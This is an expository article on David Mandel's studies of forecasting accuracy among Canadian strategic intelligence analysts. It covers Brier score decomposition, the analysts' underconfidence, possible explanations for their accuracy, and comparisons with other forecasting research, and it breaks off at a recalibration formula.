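# David R. Mandel's follow-up studies of forecasting accuracy among Canadian intelligence analysts

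## The Canadian forecasts and how they were scored

Strategic intelligence assesses foreign developments for senior government decision makers. Much of it consists of forecasts, which intelligence organisations seldom go back to check. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked one Canadian unit's forecasts and found them highly accurate, though more cautious than they needed to be. In a follow-up study, *Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts From the Intelligence Consumer's Perspective*, Mandel (2015) replaced the analysts' probabilities with the typical reader's understanding of their words, and accuracy remained high. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, studied a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the accuracy. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in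 *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, again found high accuracy and too much caution, but also found a substantial loss of accuracy when readers rely on their own interpretations of terms such as "likely".

### The division and its director

David R. Mandel is a behavioural scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency, and studies how people make judgments under uncertainty. Alan Barnes came to the subject as director of the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The secretariat produces strategic intelligence within the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

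Mandel described their collaboration in an article for the magazine Policy Options. Barnes had followed the lead of Sherman Kent, the CIA veteran whom many regard as the father of modern intelligence analysis, and had given his division a fixed lexicon of verbal probabilities, each with an assigned number. "Very unlikely" meant 10%, and "almost certain" meant 90%. For quality control, he was also already tracking how the forecast events turned out, which intelligence organisations hardly ever do because it takes so much time. When the two met, Mandel pointed out that Barnes had in effect set up a quantitative study of accuracy, and offered to do the statistics.

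This meant that Barnes co-authored a study of the division he had run. He classified the analysts as junior or senior and reviewed other experts' ratings of each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, but he did not decide whether the forecasts had come true. The overall accuracy figures therefore depend less on his judgment than the comparisons between kinds of analyst and kinds of forecast do.

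Fifteen analysts produced the forecasts, in reports from March 2005 to December 2011. They were subject specialists, normally with postgraduate degrees, and many had long experience of working or travelling in the regions they covered. They usually consulted widely with other experts and officials while drafting a forecast, and their managers then reviewed it. The internal version of each report put a number out of ten beside the words that expressed probability, so that 1/10 stood for 10%. Analysts chose from nine levels: 0%, 10%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The finished reports, which went to decision makers, kept the words but left out the numbers. In the internal version of one forecast, the analyst judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to "launch an offensive war in the coming six months".

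Mandel writes in Policy Options that the numbers served as a reminder to analysts of what their words were supposed to mean. They also made it possible to score the forecasts years later without guessing what an analyst had intended. The scores measure the work of an organisation, though. Mandel and Barnes stress that a forecast in a report is seldom one person's isolated judgment, since the manager and often several colleagues contribute to it.

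### From 3,881 judgments to 1,514 forecasts

Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 judgments from intelligence reports, counting a judgment only once if it appeared both in the key judgments at the start of a report and later in the same report. Of these, 25.3% were explanations of past or current events, and another 15% were conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". The remaining 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The analysts had classified the judgments themselves, and their managers had the final say.

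The division had assigned numerical probabilities to 1,943 of the 2,315 forecasts. The other 372 used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too imprecise to translate into numbers. It was clear whether the event had happened in 1,562 of the 1,943 cases. The other 381 were unclear, usually because the forecast was too loosely worded and the evidence was conflicting. Mandel and Barnes then dropped 30 forecasts by teams of analysts and 18 with incomplete data on factors such as difficulty and experience, and analysed the remaining 1,514.

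About 65% of the unconditional forecasts reached the main analysis. Nearly all the others were left out because the probability or the event was vague. Scoring can't show that a vague forecast was wrong, so the results mainly describe the division's clear forecasts.

Two subject specialists from outside the division coded the outcomes. Each coded a separate set of forecasts, but both also coded the same 50 as a check and agreed on 90% of them. That is respectable for events of this kind, but a 10% disagreement rate is not trivial when only about 6% of the forecasts turned out to be wrong. Some of the disagreements may have been mild, since the coders could also choose "partial occurrence", "partial nonoccurrence" or "unknown".

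In the coding, an "event" could also be something not happening, which affects how to read the results. If an analyst forecast that a certain president would not be elected, and the president lost, the coders recorded an occurrence.

### What the scores measure

The basic measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 (0.1 squared) if the event happens and 0.81 (0.9 squared) if it does not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so one failed forecast at 0.9 adds as much to the total as 81 successful ones.

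The Canadian forecasts had an average score of 0.074. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on the study, that more than half the forecasts scored either 0 or 0.01.

An average like this mixes two skills. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about three quarters of the events that analysts put at 0.75 should happen. A forecaster can have either skill without the other. Suppose that 60% of a set of events occur. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to the events that will happen and 0.4 to all the others discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the events at 0.6 always occur.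 This second forecaster is underconfident, which means that the probabilities are closer to 0.5 than the forecaster's record warrants.

Mandel and Barnes separated the two skills by grouping the forecasts under the nine probability levels of the lexicon and splitting the mean score into three parts:

mean Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

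The outcome variance is the base rate (the share of events that occurred) multiplied by one minus the base rate. It is also the score someone would get by giving the base rate as every forecast. A value of 0.240 corresponds to a split of about 60 to 40 between occurrences and nonoccurrences, in one direction or the other. This split does not show that change and continuity were almost equally common in the sample, because the coding depends on how each forecast was worded. Whether or not a government falls, one of the forecasts "The government will fall" and "The government will not fall" is coded as an occurrence and the other as a nonoccurrence.

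The discrimination term is the average squared difference between the share of events that occurred at each probability level and the base rate, with each level weighted by its number of forecasts. It is large when events rated "almost certain" happen far more often than events rated "very unlikely". It cannot exceed the outcome variance, so dividing it by that variance gives a proportion, in this case 0.182 / 0.240, or 76%. This is the sense in which the forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes.

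The calibration term is calculated the same way, but with the stated probability in place of the base rate, and lower values are better. The square root of 0.016 is about 0.13, so the stated probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points.

Nearly all of that error was underconfidence. On a signed index, where negative values indicate underconfidence and positive values overconfidence, the forecasts scored −0.076, meaning that the stated probabilities were on average 7.6 percentage points closer to 0.5 than the outcomes justified. High forecasts were too low and low forecasts too high, and these errors cancelled, leaving the average forecast within one percentage point of the base rate. Despite this underconfidence, the analysts made few forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6.

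Two further measures assess discrimination alone. The simpler one is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 0.5, which was 94%. The other is the area under the ROC curve, which plots correct alarms against false alarms as the threshold for predicting an event changes. The area is the chance that the analysts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that occurred than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. It runs from 0.5 (no discrimination) to 1 (perfect discrimination). For the Canadian forecasts it was 0.940, and its similarity to the 94% is a coincidence.

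Mandel and Barnes tested how much the excluded third of the forecasts could change the result. When they included the ambiguous outcomes, coding them as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 according to the balance of evidence, the mean Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. When they included the forecasts without numbers, treating each as a probability of 0.5, it came to 0.097. Both scores are still far better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always giving a probability of 0.5. The first check is lenient, though, because even a completely certain forecast scores only 0.25 when the outcome is coded as 0.5, whereas it would score 1 if it were wrong.

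The Brier score also has a limit that reanalyzing the same scores would not remove. It penalizes a missed event exactly as much as an equally confident false alarm and gives every forecast the same weight, so an analyst whose only mistake was to miss a world war would have an excellent score. Tetlock and Mellers, whose own research has the same problem, note that governments do not see errors this way.

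### The comparison with Tetlock's experts

These results looked remarkable partly because experts had done poorly in an earlier project. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on almost 20 years of experts' forecasts of political and economic events. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes. They might consider whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would fall below, within or above a given range.

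Mandel and Barnes compared their results with Tetlock's. His best forecasters' predictions explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes, while the Canadian analysts' predictions explained 76%. The analysts' typical calibration error was 25% smaller. The analysts were underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident.

The gap is large, but it is hard to say how much of it reflects skill. Tetlock's forecasts often looked five years ahead or more. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59% covered less than six months and 96% less than a year, according to Tetlock and Mellers. Far less can happen to upset a forecast over six months than over five years. The questions also differed, and there is no common scale for comparing their difficulty. Tetlock and Mellers compare the problem to weather forecasting, where a good Brier score is much easier to get in Phoenix than in St. Louis. The 76%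 figure has the same limitation, because dividing by the outcome variance corrects for the base rate but not for how predictable the events were.

Tetlock's experts were also guaranteed anonymity, while the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and to the officials who used them. Tetlock and Mellers think this kind of accountability improves judgment, and they offer some suggestive evidence from a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe the competition and the methods of their own team, the Good Judgment Project, which won it. Over time spans like those in the Canadian study, the project's best teams reached Brier scores similar to the analysts'. Good forecasters outside government can evidently score this well when the questions are short-range and the working conditions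 favourable, so the contrast with 2005 looks less like the result of a special talent among intelligence analysts.

In Policy Options, Mandel observed that the analysts had outperformed even the best statistical models Tetlock tested. He thought the studies were too different for quick explanations, but he was equally sceptical of people who wanted to explain the good results away.

### The later papers

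In March 2014, Mandel, Barnes and Richards published *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, an earlier analysis of 1,422 forecasts, some of them from the reports of interdepartmental committees. They too found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. The paper on 1,514 forecasts followed in July. Its data are public in Open Canada's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020), which includes the probability, outcome and Brier score of each forecast.

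Mandel reanalysed the same forecasts in October 2015, using numbers that participants in an experiment had assigned to the verbal probabilities. The larger study by Mandel and Barnes (hereafter "the 2018 paper") appeared online in October 2017 and in print in 2018. Of its 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 were codable, meaning they had a clear outcome and a probability term that could be given a number. Mandel and Irwin published their review of the whole programme in July 2021, with new analyses of the data from the earlier phases.

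These papers largely reuse the same forecasts, and the 2021 analyses add no new ones. Their agreement that the forecasts were highly accurate and underconfident is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among studies of different intelligence organisations would be. Any peculiarity of Barnes's division, or of how the coders judged its outcomes, could affect all their results.

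## Three explanations of the accuracy and the 2018 test

Barnes's division may have scored so well because of its procedures, because its analysts had to answer for their forecasts, or because the questions were easy. If the procedures explain the scores, other agencies could copy them. Those agencies already hold their analysts accountable, so if accountability is the explanation, they may be more accurate than their reputations suggest. If the questions were easy, the scores are weak evidence of anyone's skill.

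### Procedures

One argument for crediting Barnes's procedures with the accuracy is that they let analysts learn from their mistakes. An analyst who writes only that a coup "could" happen can never be wrong, so there is no mistake to learn from. Barnes's procedures attached numbers to such words, as in "very unlikely [1/10]", and he kept track of what happened, which made learning possible, at least over many forecasts.

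In *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, a chapter in a National Research Council book on intelligence analysis, Arkes and Kajdasz (2011) discuss an early report of the Canadian results and explain why such a record could help. They contrast the analysts with 198 physicians who estimated three measures of a patient's heart function before inserting a catheter that measured them. The physicians' confidence had essentially no relation to their accuracy. In normal practice, physicians see the readings without first committing to a prediction, so they can assume in hindsight that they would have been right. The Canadian analysts had committed to their predictions, and their managers could go over the hits and misses with them.

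The managers may not have done so. In 2014 Mandel and Barnes wrote that caution may serve intelligence organisations well "in the absence of systematic feedback", and that analysts who got such feedback might become bolder. The analysts' underconfidence also suggests that they learned little from the outcomes. Analysts who regularly saw their own scores should have noticed that events they called "likely" happened more often than they had said. The numbers may still have helped analysts remember what their words meant.

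### Accountability

Arkes and Kajdasz thought two other differences between the Canadian analysts and Tetlock's experts mattered most. The analysts were forecasting events they had been thinking about for a long time, whereas Tetlock's experts answered questions on the spot. Peers and superiors also examined the analysts' judgments before they became final, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous and faced no such review.

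Mandel and Barnes supported the second point with laboratory studies in which people who expected to justify their judgments processed information more deeply and were less overconfident when predicting other people's personality traits. This explanation is attractive partly because it covers the analysts' caution as well as their accuracy. An analyst who would be embarrassed if an "almost certain" forecast failed has a reason both to check the evidence again and to write "likely" instead.

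It explains the caution more easily than the accuracy, though. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an agency criticized for missing an event can start warning more often, and one criticized for a false alarm can warn less often. Neither becomes better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. This kind of pressure changes the threshold for raising an alarm, whereas the Canadian forecasts stood out for their discrimination. The review before publication could explain that discrimination only if it caught actual errors.

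Accountability is also too common to explain the accuracy by itself. Arkes and Kajdasz describe how Israeli military intelligence mistook Egypt's preparations for war in 1973 for annual exercises. Those analysts presumably answered to superiors too. The case shows that oversight by superiors doesn't always correct a mistake that analysts share, though one failure can't establish an agency's average accuracy.

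### Easy questions

Tetlock and Mellers argue that nobody can tell how hard the Canadian questions were. The short time spans and many near-perfect scores suggest that the questions may have been easy, though Tetlock and Mellers do not claim to know this. Experts classified 55% of the forecasts as "harder", to which Tetlock and Mellers responded, "Harder than what?" These ratings do not rule out easy questions, because the experts made them after the fact and had no outside standard.

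Even the outcome of a question is a poor guide to its difficulty, because an uneventful outcome can make a hard question look easy. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. No clash occurs, and a rater calls the question easy. Yet a single trigger-happy junior officer may have been all it would have taken to start one, in which case a forecaster who gave a clash a substantial probability was not foolish.

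Another reason for suspicion is that intelligence analysts largely choose their own questions. The organisers of a forecasting tournament can pick events whose outcomes seem uncertain, whereas an analyst writing a report can forecast that a government will survive the next six months and say nothing definite about which minister will lose office. This need not be evasive, since a decision maker may badly need to hear that a war is unlikely. But a high score could partly reflect good judgment about which forecasts to make.

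### Forecasts from outside the division

The 2018 paper offers some evidence on the procedures, because it includes forecasts from outside Barnes's division. Mandel gives the details in his chapter of a 2020 NATO report, SAS-114. Of the 3,622 forecasts, 2,629 had clear outcomes, and 2,013 of those were codable. The division produced 1,735 of these, and the other 278 came from elsewhere.

The outside forecasts were about as accurate as the division's, though they should have been clearly worse if Barnes's procedures were the main reason for the accuracy. The mean Brier score was 0.059 for the division's forecasts and 0.058 for the outside ones, and the areas under the ROC curve were 0.96 and 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant.

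This result doesn't rule out a real difference, because there were only 278 outside forecasts. The scores of individual forecasts might have a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is plausible when most are close to zero and about one in twenty goes badly wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean scores would then extend about 0.02 in either direction. That would rule out the possibility that outside forecasts had twice the division's true error, but not that procedures cut the division's error by a quarter. The actual interval is probably wider, because forecasts about the same crisis tend to succeed or fail together.

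The areas under the ROC curve leave even more uncertainty about whether the two groups differed. The gap of 0.03 could matter, because it means that for a random pair of events, one that occurred and one that didn't, the outside forecasts ranked them in the wrong order 7% of the time, compared with 4% for the division. If about half the events occurred, a standard approximation puts the confidence interval for the gap at roughly zero to 0.06, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a considerable advantage for Barnes's analysts. The nearly identical Brier scores don't rule out such an advantage, since better calibration or a more lopsided base rate can make up for weaker discrimination.

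The comparison also cannot show one benefit that the procedures may well have had, because it covers only codable forecasts. If the lexicon mainly made analysts write forecasts that someone could check, units without it would have produced more vague ones, and the researchers would have dropped those before comparing the scores. The division may also have influenced the outside forecasts. The earlier analysis by Mandel and colleagues drew partly on interdepartmental committee reports, and if the 278 include such reports, Barnes's analysts may have contributed to some of them.

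Still, the result makes it unlikely that the procedures explain most of the accuracy. It doesn't help distinguish between the remaining explanations, because the outside analysts presumably also had managers and sceptical readers, and their questions may have been equally easy.

### Two tests of ease

To test whether easy topics explained the results, Mandel and Barnes first compared the key judgments, which highlight a report's main conclusions, with the general set of forecasts. If the good scores came from safe, trivial forecasts elsewhere in the reports, the key judgments should have been less accurate, but they were equally accurate.

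This is decent evidence against padding, but weaker evidence against the idea that the forecasts were easy, because a forecast can be important without being difficult. In the 2014 data, the correlation between the experts' ratings of importance and difficulty was only 0.17. Analysts and managers may also prefer to highlight the conclusions they are surest of. And if nearly all the forecasts were easy, the two sets would have had similar scores regardless of which forecasts were highlighted.

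The other test used the analysts' own certainty. Mandel and Barnes took probabilities of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95 as a sign that a forecast was easy, and compared these forecasts with the rest. If easy forecasts were responsible for the good results, the very certain ones should have discriminated better. According to the journal abstract, they discriminated less well, and the two sets did not differ in calibration. In the NATO chapter, however, Mandel reports no significant difference in discrimination. These findings differ, possibly because they rest on different measures.

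The test assumes that more certain forecasts were easier to make, but the analysts' underconfidence is a reason to doubt this. If an analyst cautiously gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events that are practically bound to happen, all ten forecasts count as "less certain", and they improve that group's record when the events happen. The test then counts these easy successes as successes on harder forecasts.

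The cut-off makes this problem worse. On the division's nine-level scale, only 0% and 100% count as very certain, so "almost certain" (90%) and "very unlikely" (10%) fall into the other group. Many of the forecasts that Tetlock and Mellers had in mind when they pointed to the near-perfect scores would therefore be in the wrong group.

If the very certain forecasts discriminated less well, as the abstract says, then either the analysts were worse at easy questions than at hard ones, which would be odd, or their certainty was not a good sign that a question was easy. The second seems more likely, but it undermines the test, which assumes that certainty indicates ease. Mandel and Barnes are justified in saying that they found no support for the idea that the topics were easy. These two comparisons are not enough to support their stronger conclusion that the skill was not mainly due to the choice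 of easy topics.

### Setting the vague forecasts to 0.5

The larger sample had more uncodable forecasts, 1,609 out of 3,622, or 44%. Subtracting the figures in the NATO chapter shows that 993 had no clear outcome and another 616 had a clear outcome but no usable probability. Mandel and Barnes checked how much the uncodable forecasts could matter by giving each a probability of 0.5, as though the analysts had followed a rule of "cautious ignorance".

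Each of these forecasts then scores 0.25 whatever happened, so nobody has to decide how the events turned out. Using the division's 0.059 for all the codable forecasts, since the other group's score was almost identical, the pooled score works out as follows:

(2,013 × 0.059 + 1,609 × 0.25) / 3,622 ≈ 0.144

That is more than twice the score of the codable forecasts alone, but well below 0.25. Mandel and Barnes report that the pooled forecasts still beat various guessing strategies by a large margin.

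For words such as "could", 0.5 is a reasonable guess at the meaning. But it can be too lenient on a forecast that had a definite probability and an unclear outcome. If an analyst gave 0.9 to an event that in fact did not happen, the forecast should score 0.81, but the check records 0.25. Still, the uncodable forecasts would have to average about 0.49 for the whole set to score as badly as someone who always says 0.5. Forecasts of 0.9 would have to fail about 60% of the time to do that badly, so it is safe to conclude that the full set was more accurate than coin-tossing.

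Beating a coin toss is a weak test of skill, however. In their abstract, Mandel and Barnes call the benchmarks "guesswork strategies" and do not mention the most important comparison here, a forecaster who always predicts no change. Such a forecaster can be very accurate over a few months. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, similarly says that analysts do quite well when they extrapolate from the present, but that even the most experienced do no better than random guessing when they forecast a break from the norm.

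Mandel and Barnes quoted two forecasts as examples in 2014, and both predicted continuity. One was the 10% forecast of an offensive war. The other gave a 90% chance that distrust would keep a country and an armed or political group, called only "Group Y", from turning a relationship of convenience into a stronger alliance. If neither the war nor the alliance came about, a forecaster who gave any change a 0% chance would have scored 0 on both, and the analysts would have scored 0.01 on each. Two examples are too few to tell what the other forecasts were like, but they illustrate why this benchmark would be worth having.

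A rule that gives every change a probability of zero scores 0 when nothing changes and 1 when something does, so its mean Brier score equals the share of cases in which something changed. It would match the division's score of 0.059 if that share were about 6%. The analysts did better than the rule if changes were more common than that among the forecast events, and worse if they were rarer. The overall base rate doesn't show how common change was, because it partly reflects how the analysts worded their forecasts. Finding out would require coding each forecast as a prediction of change or continuity.

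### Later tests

Having different forecasters answer the same questions is a more direct way to deal with question difficulty. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, according to which the best methods from the US forecasting tournament reportedly produced more accurate forecasts than the intelligence community's. If that is right, access to secrets and accountability to superiors do not guarantee the best available forecasts.

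Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, applied this idea to actual intelligence reports. They compared professional analysts' forecasts with those of a market where people from across the US intelligence community could bet on comparable questions. This design can show whether analysts do better or worse than another forecasting method on questions of similar difficulty, which the Canadian studies cannot. A 2019 commentary in the same journal, *Too soon to tell*, rejects any firm conclusion from the study that the market was better.

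Tests of this kind are rare. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) instead studied 105 assessments that junior analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces wrote during a four-week training course between 2018 and 2023. The trainees forecast real events, but they used only open sources and had no special knowledge of their topics.

The researchers rated each report's rigour on seven criteria from the US intelligence community's analytic standards, including how well the author explained uncertainties, considered alternatives and argued for the conclusion. Each criterion was worth up to three points. More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.36 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). The difference was clearer when the researchers set aside the 50–50 forecasts. Reports with forecasts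 on the right side of 0.5 were considerably more rigorous than those with forecasts on the wrong side.

This gives some support to the idea that good procedures improve forecasts, but four of the seven criteria, including the description of sources and the analysis of alternatives, had no significant relation to the Brier score. The study is correlational, so more capable trainees may have both written better reports and made better forecasts. The raters may also have known how some of the events had turned out.

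The trainees' 50–50 forecasts were less rigorous than the successful ones, and the events in question happened only 28% of the time. The trainees therefore seem to have used 50–50 in many cases where better analysis could have justified a lower probability. Vague forecasts in the Canadian reports might likewise reflect weaker analysis as well as real uncertainty. If so, assigning them all 0.5, as the Canadian check did, measures how much the vagueness reduced accuracy but doesn't explain why the forecasts were vague.

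The trainees' mean Brier score was 0.185, far worse than the 0.074 in the 2014 Canadian study and hardly better than the 0.19 they would have got by giving the base rate every time. Manger and van der Weide suggest that the trainees did worse than the Canadians because they had less experience, less knowledge of their subjects and fewer sources, and because their instructors held them accountable for their process rather than for the outcome. The groups differed in all these ways at once, so comparing their scores cannot show which difference mattered.

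A comparison within the Dutch data is more informative. The researchers classified the forecasts as easy or difficult, following the Canadian method. The difficult ones were significantly less accurate, although the reports behind them were just as rigorous, which suggests that question difficulty itself affected accuracy, at least among these trainees.

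## Experience, difficulty and excessive caution

### Senior and junior analysts

Lack of experience may partly explain why the Dutch trainees did so much worse than the Canadians. Mandel and Barnes found a similar gap within Barnes's division in 2014, where senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.951 and 0.909, which means that senior analysts ranked about 5% of event pairs in the wrong order and junior analysts about 9%. Seven of the 15 analysts counted as senior, and they made 1,027 of the 1,514 forecasts (68%).

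Barnes generally used "senior", which was not a formal rank, for analysts with more than four years in the secretariat, but he made exceptions for people who had worked in a similar unit or had long experience working or travelling in their region. Two analysts became senior during the study, so they contributed forecasts to both groups.

Mandel and Barnes write that experience "led to" better discrimination, but this comparison can't establish that experience caused the difference. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the calculation treats the forecasts as independent, even though 15 analysts made an average of about 100 each. If some analysts were more talented than others or covered an unusually calm country, the real margin of error is larger. The result would no longer be significant if the standard errors were 14% too small.

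Something other than experience may also explain the gap between senior and junior analysts. Weak forecasters may leave before their fifth year, and managers may give senior and junior analysts different topics. Mandel and Barnes fitted a model that predicted outcomes from the stated probability, difficulty, importance, time frame and experience. In that model, senior analysts' probabilities did not predict outcomes significantly better than junior analysts' did. The model measures something slightly different from the ROC curve and could have missed a real effect, but the evidence that experience helps looks fragile. Managers' edits, on the other hand, could have hidden part of a real gap if managers corrected more of the novices' mistakes. Following the same people as they gained experience would be a better test, but only two analysts changed groups.

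The abstracts of Mandel and Barnes's 2018 paper and Mandel and Irwin's review mention no new test of experience. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts, with 0 to 24 years in intelligence, on the populations of large cities. Years of experience had no significant correlation with calibration. This does not contradict the 2014 result, which concerned discrimination. Mandel and Barnes also found that experience had no effect on underconfidence, so even if senior analysts had learned to tell likely events from unlikely ones, they had apparently not learned how good at it they were.

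### Harder and more important forecasts

The evidence that difficulty affects discrimination is stronger. The area under the ROC curve was 0.966 for forecasts that experts rated easier and 0.913 for harder ones (p < 0.001). On the signed index, where negative values mean underconfidence, the median was −0.044 for easier forecasts and −0.106 for harder ones.

The Canadian analysts' results reverse the familiar hard–easy effect, in which people usually lower their confidence too little as questions get harder. For example, someone might be 85% confident and 90% accurate on easy questions, but 75% confident and only 60% accurate on hard ones. Hard questions therefore tend to produce overconfidence, while easy ones reduce it or even produce underconfidence. The analysts were less accurate on harder forecasts, but their confidence seems to have dropped even more than their accuracy. Mandel and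 Barnes take this as evidence that easy questions were not the main cause of the underconfidence, since the analysts should otherwise have been more underconfident on the easier forecasts.

Forecasts that mattered more to policy were also more underconfident, with a median of −0.071 against −0.044 for less important ones, but the two groups did not differ in discrimination. When Mandel and Barnes considered difficulty and importance together, each predicted underconfidence, but the two accounted for only about an eighth of its variation. Whether a forecast's time horizon was longer or shorter than six months made no significant difference.

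Mandel and Barnes seem to have measured underconfidence by giving every forecast the average score for its probability level. Their index had a standard deviation of 0.096 across forecasts. Given the mean Brier score of 0.074, the standard deviation would have been about 0.26 if each forecast's score had depended on its own outcome. Harder forecasts could therefore look more underconfident just because analysts more often put them at 25% or 75%, where the average error may have been larger. If harder forecasts at 75% failed more often than easier ones, the index would not show the difference.

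The calibration curves avoid this problem because Mandel and Barnes estimated them separately for easier and harder forecasts. Both curves showed underconfidence, which was more pronounced above 0.5 for the easier forecasts and below 0.5 for the harder ones. The harder forecasts were clearly not overconfident, which is unusual. But the argument that easy questions don't explain the underconfidence depends on the harder forecasts being more underconfident than the easier ones, which is less certain.

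### Why the analysts were cautious

Mandel thinks analysts who have to answer for their forecasts protect themselves by sounding less certain than they could. This pressure should be greatest when a question is difficult or important, which fits the pattern above. The analysts still usually favoured one outcome clearly, making few forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6. Mandel and Barnes suggest that they were following a professional norm of being informative without overstating their case.

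The larger sample fits this explanation less well. In Mandel's NATO chapter, the confidence index was −0.08 for the division's forecasts and −0.03 for those from elsewhere. Accountability alone does not explain the difference, since the outside analysts presumably faced it too. Barnes's tracking of outcomes may have made his analysts more careful. But the outside forecasts also seemed to discriminate slightly less well, and forecasters who are equally bold but less accurate will be less underconfident. Writing numbers beside the words cannot fully explain the caution, because Mandel and Irwin found significant underconfidence whether or not analysts had assigned numbers.

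Kelly and Mandel tested this more directly. The analysts in their study answered anonymously and had little reason to fear blame, so the researchers expected them to be overconfident. They were overconfident when asked for ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Only about 56% of the ranges did, averaged over tests before and after a training course. But when they judged whether statements comparing two cities were true, their confidence was on average 12 percentage points below their accuracy.

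The second task is more like the Canadian forecasts, because both involve judging how likely a claim is to be true. Analysts can evidently be underconfident on such a task without any pressure to protect themselves. However, they got 80% of these questions right before the training, so the hard–easy effect could explain their underconfidence. Accountability may still have added to the caution in the intelligence reports.

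A more mundane explanation is that the division's scale had no level between 0.9 and 1. An analyst who thought an event 96% likely had to either understate the chance or claim certainty. Many would choose 0.9, making their forecasts look underconfident. This probably explains some of the caution at the ends of the scale, but not all of the analysts' caution. A forecast of 0.9 or 0.1 can be underconfident by at most 0.1, whereas the median for harder forecasts was −0.106. Leaving aside the 50–50 forecasts, at least half of the harder ones must therefore have been closer to the middle, where analysts could have chosen a bolder level.

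Mandel also notes in his NATO chapter that there is underconfidence in forecasting tournaments, whose participants do not have to defend their forecasts to government officials. One possible reason is that combining people's opinions can make a forecast too cautious. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each has separate evidence that justifies a probability of 75%. Their combined evidence justifies about 96%, but if they average their opinions, they still get 75%. Some of the Canadian analysts' caution could have come from compromise during consultation and review. Comparing drafts from before and after review would help show whether it did.

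Accountability does not always make analysts cautious. US intelligence analysts presumably had to defend their work too, but some of their judgments were overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. Those judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Friedman also notes that the 99 US forecasts in Stastny and Lehner's study were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

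### Overconfident officials

Friedman's own study found severe overconfidence among people who work in national security. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials at four advanced military education programmes, including the Canadian Forces College, made more than 60,000 probability judgments. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and 73% were serving military personnel. Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

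Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The officials had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled the benefit. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

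The officials Friedman surveyed also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. He asked some how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. The Canadian forecasts showed no such bias, since their average almost matched the base rate.

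Most of the survey questions concerned present facts, but the officials were even more overconfident in their 2,546 forecasts, so the type of question does not explain the contrast with the Canadian analysts. The use of numbers does not explain it either, because when a random subset of officials answered in words, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

The way the two groups worked is a more plausible explanation. The officials gave quick, intuitive answers to questions they had not chosen, often on subjects outside their expertise. The Canadian analysts were specialists who largely chose their own questions and refined their forecasts through consultation and review. The survey questions were also hard for the officials, and people are usually overconfident on hard questions. Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition and leaves open whether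 an organisation's procedures increase or reduce the bias.

The survey makes it less likely that people in national security are cautious by temperament, but it cannot show whether the Canadian analysts' caution came from expertise, consultation, fear of blame or the choice of questions. A study could separate some of these causes by recording analysts' immediate estimates and then their reviewed forecasts on the same questions.

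Training that helps overconfident officials could make cautious analysts worse. Friedman had a random group of officials read about earlier participants' overconfidence, which took two minutes on average. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the control group, and 91% of the improvement came from being less certain. Kelly and Mandel found that a commercial course of three to four hours also made analysts less confident. Their ranges improved, but they were already underconfident on the true/false questions and became more so.

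### Making the forecasts bolder

Barnes's analysts needed the opposite correction, and Mandel and Barnes showed how to make it after the fact. They moved each forecast away from 0.5 with this formula:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

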